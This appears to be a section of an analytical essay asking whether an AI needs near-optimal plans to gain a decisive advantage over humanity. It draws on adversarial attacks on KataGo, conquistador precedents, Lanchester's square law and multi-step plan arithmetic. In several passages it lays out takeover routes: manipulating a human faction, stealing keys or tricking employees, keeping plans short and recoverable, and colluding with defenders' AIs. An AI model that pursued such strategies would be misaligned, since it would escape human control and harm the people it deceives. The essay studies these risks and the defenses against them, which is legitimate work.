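KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. If both sides play each color equally often, two perfect players would each earn half the points on average, so an opponent's 97% win rate against KataGo means that its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

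The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily, although it wins against a program that beats professionals. People can also learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

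Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it played far above human level and because Go is itself a contest against an opponent. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, and idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium. But its training opponents shared its blind spot, so they never exploited it.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two of their own. Each protected well against the adversaries it was designed for, but newly trained ones still won many games, even when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move:

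| Defense | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that show the attack (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the adversary and the defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The new attacks mostly used rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which human players would handle easily. The defenses did make attacks harder. An adversary trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a program robust, and they also suggest methods like DeepNash's, which aim for an equilibrium directly.

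As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. Twenty games against Niemeijer therefore can't rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos. But the attack on KataGo required a fixed copy to practice against and a very large number of practice games, which a real opponent may not allow.

### Strong play without a solution

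Nobody knows the result of perfect play in chess or in Go, even on a 9-by-9 Go board. Complete tables for chess cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), which describes a large collection of analyzed Go openings, reports that most lines previously considered draws stayed stable as the analysis deepened, but that the ratings of some moves changed a great deal.

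These games are harder in theory than the problems in earlier sections. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes exponential time. Unlike the limits on approximation, this result holds even if P equals NP. Yet chess programs have played far better than people for two decades.

This counts against the claim that intractability keeps a powerful agent only slightly above humans. A program can beat people by finding better moves than they do, whether or not either side is close to perfect play. It can still be easy to exploit, because being hard to exploit requires having no weakness that any opponent could find. In chess and Go, where nothing is hidden, a single weakness can be enough for an opponent to exploit. If a program always answers a position with the same move, anyone who finds one winning line against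 it can repeat that line in every game.

### Safe play and winning play

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an exploitability of 0.001 does at most 0.001 per game worse than the game's value on average, however intelligent the opponent is. This guarantee could in principle protect people from a much more capable adversary. But it doesn't help a player whose position is already lost, since even perfect play from there loses. It also covers only the moves in the model that the player solved, and an opponent in a real conflict may invent a move that the model doesn't include.

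Equilibrium play also gives up possible winnings. Against someone who always plays rock, picking each move with equal probability breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every round. A player who plays paper in half the rounds and picks with equal probability in the rest wins an average of 0.5 per round, but loses an average of 0.5 per round if the opponent switches to scissors.

In poker, an equilibrium strategy profits from some of an opponent's mistakes, such as folding good hands, without adjusting to them, but it earns less than a strategy designed for that opponent. Which strategy earns more can also depend on the opponent's habits. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) tested a new strategy for the end of poker tournaments against simple programs that bet all their chips on a fixed share of hands. The new strategy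 did better than a standard solver's strategy when that share was 40% or more, and worse when it was 30% or less.

An agent that wants to beat weaker opponents by as much as possible has a reason to depart from equilibrium, but any opponent who notices can then exploit it. An extreme example is the adversary trained against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, which beats KataGo almost every time but loses to amateurs.

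## Whether decisive advantage needs near-optimal plans

A strategy can be far from optimal and still beat every opponent it faces. KataGo was stronger than any human for years before anyone found its weakness. Some writers infer that an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity without near-optimal plans, as long as its plans were better than people's. Others reply that better planning helps little in an unpredictable world, that people will have AI tools of their own, or that defenders can create problems for an attacker that no planner can solve.

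### Better than the opponent

Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP, if true, plausibly limits human brains as much as computers. Robots out to defeat humanity would need only imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones people evolved, not fast solutions to every NP problem. Aaronson is right that an obstacle both sides face doesn't protect the weaker one, but his remark leaves open how much better the heuristics would have to be.

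Gwern argues that a gain in intelligence can bring a lot of power even if returns diminish steeply. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so each added neuron probably helped less than the one before. Yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, came to control the planet. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, because the brain has a fixed number of cells, uses little energy and sends slow signals.

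The comparison may overstate the importance of brains. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that people made most of their progress without any change in their brains. They think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more prior work to build on, not because he was cleverer.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which attributes human power to the use of tools. They propose replacing "intelligence" with two separate concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system can become far more capable without becoming more powerful if people and organizations keep control of it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to keep control, and think controlling AI will become a growing share of human work.

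An AI trained on human writing would start with much of the knowledge that Newton had to wait for, and it could use the same tools as people. At first it would lack power, meaning money, legal authority and control of machines. Some historical evidence bears on the separate question of whether a very capable agent with little power could use its capability to gain more.

### Small forces and large empires

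*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three commanders who did something like this. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and ruled through him for a time. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. The next year Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and a large army of Indigenous allies, and took the city.

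Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush at a supposedly peaceful meeting, gave orders through him, and later ruled through puppets. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His opponents had similar technology and, in several battles, more cannons.

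These plans were far from optimal. Cortés knew little about Mexico when he arrived, lost the capital once and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology and more experience of such campaigns, which helped the commanders judge whom they could win over and when they could get away with breaking their word. He concludes that an AI with similarly modest advantages might take over the world in mildly favorable circumstances.

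Historians such as Matthew Restall and Ross Hassig give more weight to Indigenous allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlán, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the force. Hassig argues that the Tlaxcalans and other allies had their own aims and made the victory possible.

Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many people on all sides, including the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma, the Spaniards' hostage. The Incas were in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories.

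Kokotajlo's best reply on disease is Afonso's campaign, which involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted only to hold ports, a much less demanding goal than ruling an empire, and he did not fully succeed. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and merchants kept using the Red Sea route.

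Other expeditions failed completely. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico City. So a small force with better weapons could not count on winning.

The objection about allies only partly counts against Kokotajlo, because the conquerors planned to have other people's armies do the fighting. He suggests that an AI might do the same by advising a human faction until the AI became the real ruler. But Cortés could recruit the Tlaxcalans only because they already wanted to be free of the Aztecs. He and Pizarro also had the advantage of surprise. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés's methods, while the Inca emperor had almost certainly never heard of them. People today, by contrast, know this history as well as any AI does.

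### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but for a day several months away, neither does much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same for companies and countries, where the outcome depends on many people reacting to one another. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has calculated an answer to every possible reply, but in politics someone would soon do something the plan hadn't accounted for.

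They support this with the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above and members of parliament 0.7. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

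This is weak evidence, because the scores reflect whom companies and voters choose, and those choices depend on many other things. In the same figures, chief executives' scores rise with company size, starting at 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees. The differences between people are also small compared with the possible difference between people and a machine.

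The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He thinks AI, like central planners, will struggle to predict complex systems because it won't have enough data. But he accepts that it may sometimes forecast more accurately than people alone, and that with rich enough data it might give reliable ranges of probability.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much better the best possible forecaster could be. Suppose a *prediction market*, where people bet on future events, gives a 50% chance to something that will happen. The essay makes three rough guesses about the best possible AI, one based on how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters. By these guesses, the AI would on average give the event a 54% to 62% chance.

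An AI that improves on the market by only four percentage points could still pick the right side of an even bet 64% of the time. Suppose it gives each such event a probability of either 64% or 36%, and these probabilities are accurate. When an event happens, the AI will have given it 64% in 64 cases out of 100 and 36% in the rest. That averages 54%, four points above even odds. This estimate is only as reliable as the guesses it starts from, but even a modest improvement in forecasting could be valuable to someone who makes many decisions.

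A reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the two would have to show that every possible strategy fails. The logic is valid, but it doesn't show that a winning strategy exists. If one does, the AI would also have to recognize it in advance, which unpredictability makes harder.

A better reply is that a long campaign doesn't require forecasting far ahead. Cortés did not foresee losing Tenochtitlán, and he recovered by finding allies and trying again. An agent that looks a few weeks ahead and revises its plan often could pursue a distant goal in the same way. Unpredictability hurts elaborate plans more than simple ones, and it affects defenders too.

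### Defenders with tools of their own

Barak and Edelman are willing to assume that someone will build an AI that far outperforms every human today and pursues long-term goals. But that AI would face people equipped with what they call short-term AI, systems that produce work people can judge on its own merits, such as a computer program or a design for a bridge. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive whose engineers and advisers are AIs.

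Checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took centuries to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. People could therefore use ideas they would never have had themselves, as long as an AI could explain them.

Chess is a bad precedent for this kind of partnership. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that tournaments for these teams seem to have died out, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI predicted the success of new companies better than people, and that including a human made the predictions worse.

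However, a person who always plays the program's move plays as well as the program, so a human partner does harm only by overruling good advice. People with AI advisers would therefore be at a disadvantage mainly if the best strategies were like the queen sacrifice, which nobody can check without following a huge number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are rarely useful outside games. If they are wrong, cautious people would reject some of the best advice they got.

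They also argue that it is hard to train an AI on long tasks because it has few successes to learn from. If each step has a 5% chance of a dead end, only 36% of attempts get through 20 steps to a reward, and only 0.6% get through 100.

Long tasks may be less of an obstacle for AI than Kapoor and Narayanan expected. In May 2026 Google claimed that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues criticized the claim because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had not released the code. But they accepted that there is growing evidence of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. However, a political campaign may not give the frequent signs of whether it is working that a program does.

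People with the same tools may not be able to use them equally fast. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most organizations to adopt AI slowly, because they have to change how they work and comply with regulations. They note that an attacker doesn't have to do either. The danger from misuse therefore depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society has invested in protecting itself. They want governments to spread defenses widely rather than rely mainly on keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it.

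oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to their inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. A slow change can still lead to something different in kind. She agrees with many of their policies, however, and thinks it especially important to keep improving defenses while adversaries improve their attacks.

### Barriers built from hard problems

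Defenders might also be able to use intractability. Adams (2026), in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complains that nobody can prove what an AI could or couldn't do by appealing to its "intelligence", because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that applies to every solver, however clever. He proposes using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages, but admits that he has not worked out how to apply this to AI safety in general.

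A simple case would be a factory that accepts orders only with a *digital signature*, a number that the customer computes from the order and a secret key. The factory can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but as far as anyone knows, forging one with an ordinary computer would take far longer than the age of the universe. A nearly correct signature is useless, as is a nearly correct key.

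Here the defender sets the threshold. Adding one bit to the key of a good cipher doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds negligible work for the defender. A more intelligent attacker gains nothing unless it finds a flaw. The argument that adequate plans suffice does not apply to a direct attack on such a barrier.

However, Adams's own examples are finding the shortest route, satisfying a formula and packing a knapsack. Solvers handle many large instances of all three, so these problems would be unreliable barriers.

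An AI might also get around a barrier without breaking it. If it couldn't forge a signature, it might steal a key, trick an employee who has one, or find a factory that doesn't require signatures. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools will make much more use of *formally verified* software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. This would remove many of the flaws that let attackers in, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes in the specification or stop an employee from being tricked.

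Adams also expects hard problems that arise naturally to limit AIs, just as they limit people. If both face the same limits, Aaronson's remark applies, and the more capable one can still win. But these problems may help defenders indirectly. An agent that can't calculate whether a new machine will work has to build and test it, which takes time and equipment and gives people a chance to notice.

### Winning a series

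Three simple models show when a modest advantage is enough. One is repeated play. In Gwern's chess example, the engine has an expected score of 0.94 per game, with a draw counting as half a win. If no games are drawn, the engine wins each game with probability 0.94. It then wins a best-of-five match in three games with probability 0.831, in four with probability 0.150 and in five with probability 0.018, so its total probability of winning the match is about 0.998.

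This result holds even if some games are drawn. If the engine won 88% of its games and drew the other 12%, it would fail to win a five-game match only if it drew all five, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

The model assumes that the games are independent, that the advantage never changes and that a lost game costs only one game. The last column of the table drops this final assumption and shows what happens if a single loss ends the contest:

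| Chance of winning one game | Best of five | Best of 101 | Five wins in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 5% |
| 64% | 75% | 99.8% | 11% |
| 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 73% |

Investment is like a long match, because someone who picks the right side 64% of the time and never bets too much will almost certainly come out ahead. If discovery would end a secret plan to seize power, the plan is closer to the case in the last column, where even an advantage like the engine's fails more than a quarter of the time.

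The same calculation can work against defenders who have to stop every attack. If each attack has only a 6% chance of success, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten will succeed. But defenders can learn from the attacks they stop, so the attacker's chances may fall from one attempt to the next.

### Quality against numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which every fighter destroys enemies at a constant rate. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of fighters on each side and *a* and *b* are their rates, then *A* shrinks at the rate *bB* and *B* shrinks at the rate *aA*. It follows that

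*aA*² − *bB*²

stays the same throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the *square law*.

Suppose two sides have 1,000 fighters each and one is 20% better, so their strengths are 1.2 to 1. When the weaker side has no one left, the stronger still has 0.2 of its original 1.2, or a sixth of its strength. Since strength depends on the square of the numbers, it has √(1/6), or about 41%, of its fighters left. One side is completely defeated because of a small difference in quality, as Gwern's argument about small advantages would suggest.

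Numbers matter even more than quality, however. A side that faces twice as many opponents needs four times their quality to avoid losing. The Aztecs had 80,000 warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlán, by the lowest of Kokotajlo's estimates. Without allies, 1,000 Spaniards would have needed 6,400 times the Aztecs' quality. For an AI in such a contest, running twice as many copies would help as much as making each copy four times as effective.

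The square law assumes that every fighter can reach every enemy, that nobody retreats or surrenders, and that no reinforcements arrive. In a narrow street, where fighters meet one at a time, strength is closer to quality times numbers. A side that is 20% better than an equally large enemy then ends with only 17% of its fighters, but a side outnumbered two to one needs only twice the enemy's quality to match it. Under the square law, a side can also benefit from dividing the enemy, and can match twice as many opponents of equal quality if they arrive in four equal groups, one after another. The law fits some historical battles, such as Iwo Jima in 1945, much better than others.

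In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months after his essay, Kokotajlo criticized what he saw as a simplistic model of military takeover. The square law shows why Cortés needed to change who was on which side, which is largely how he won. But it can't explain his victory, because it assumes the two sides are fixed.

### Plans with many steps

The third model is a plan whose steps must all succeed. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of success, the plan succeeds 36% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 99% more than doubles the plan's chance, to 82%. This supports Gwern's point that a slightly lower chance of a blunder at each action adds up to a large advantage. It also supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about long plans, because a 100-step plan with 99% reliability per step succeeds only 37% of the time.

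The table compares some ways of changing the plan:

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 steps at 95% | 36% |
| 20 steps at 99% | 82% |
| 5 steps at 95% | 77% |
| 20 steps at 95%, with a second try at each | 95% |
| 20 steps at 95%, with unlimited tries, but one failure in five ends the plan | 81% |

Allowing a second try helps more than raising every step's reliability to 99%, and a crude five-step plan does almost as well as a very reliable twenty-step one. An agent might therefore gain more from keeping its plan short and being able to recover than from finding the best way to do each step.

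These figures assume that the agent notices each failure and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If a step failed because the agent misunderstood the situation, trying again may not help. The last row shows how much the plan's success depends on what happens after a failure. Defenders can reduce an attacker's chances without planning better than it does, for example by monitoring their systems so that more failures end the plan.

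### How high the threshold is and who sets it

How good a plan has to be depends on its goal. Taking over a government requires a much better plan than stealing money from one company, and a decisive advantage requires prevailing over all opposition. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months, but his successors did not complete the conquest until 1572.

In 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of several real organizations. These intrusions show that agents can carry out multi-step attacks, but each intrusion only had to get past the defenses of particular organizations. To gain a decisive advantage, an agent would have to keep control after people notice it and begin to disconnect computers, cut off its money and warn one another. An intrusion can also make the next one harder, because other organizations can fix the same weakness.

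Defenders can raise some thresholds with secret keys, offline backups, or rules that require several people to approve an action. An adequate plan is most likely to succeed where defenders have not done this, perhaps because they did not think of the attack.

If defenders have equally good AI and use it promptly, the quality of plan an attacker needs rises along with the attacker's abilities. Whether defenders would have that help depends partly on the goals of their AI systems. Kokotajlo expects AIs to be good at coordinating with one another, even while they compete, so the defenders' systems might join the attacker. Barak and Edelman think systems with only short-term goals would have no reason to join, but they acknowledge that training an AI only on short tasks could accidentally give it long-term goals.

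Resources can make up for poor planning, as numbers do in the square law. An agent that controls many computers can make more attempts and recover from more mistakes. If it runs on only a few computers, and the company that owns them could switch it off, it has to make far fewer mistakes or persuade someone with more resources to help it.
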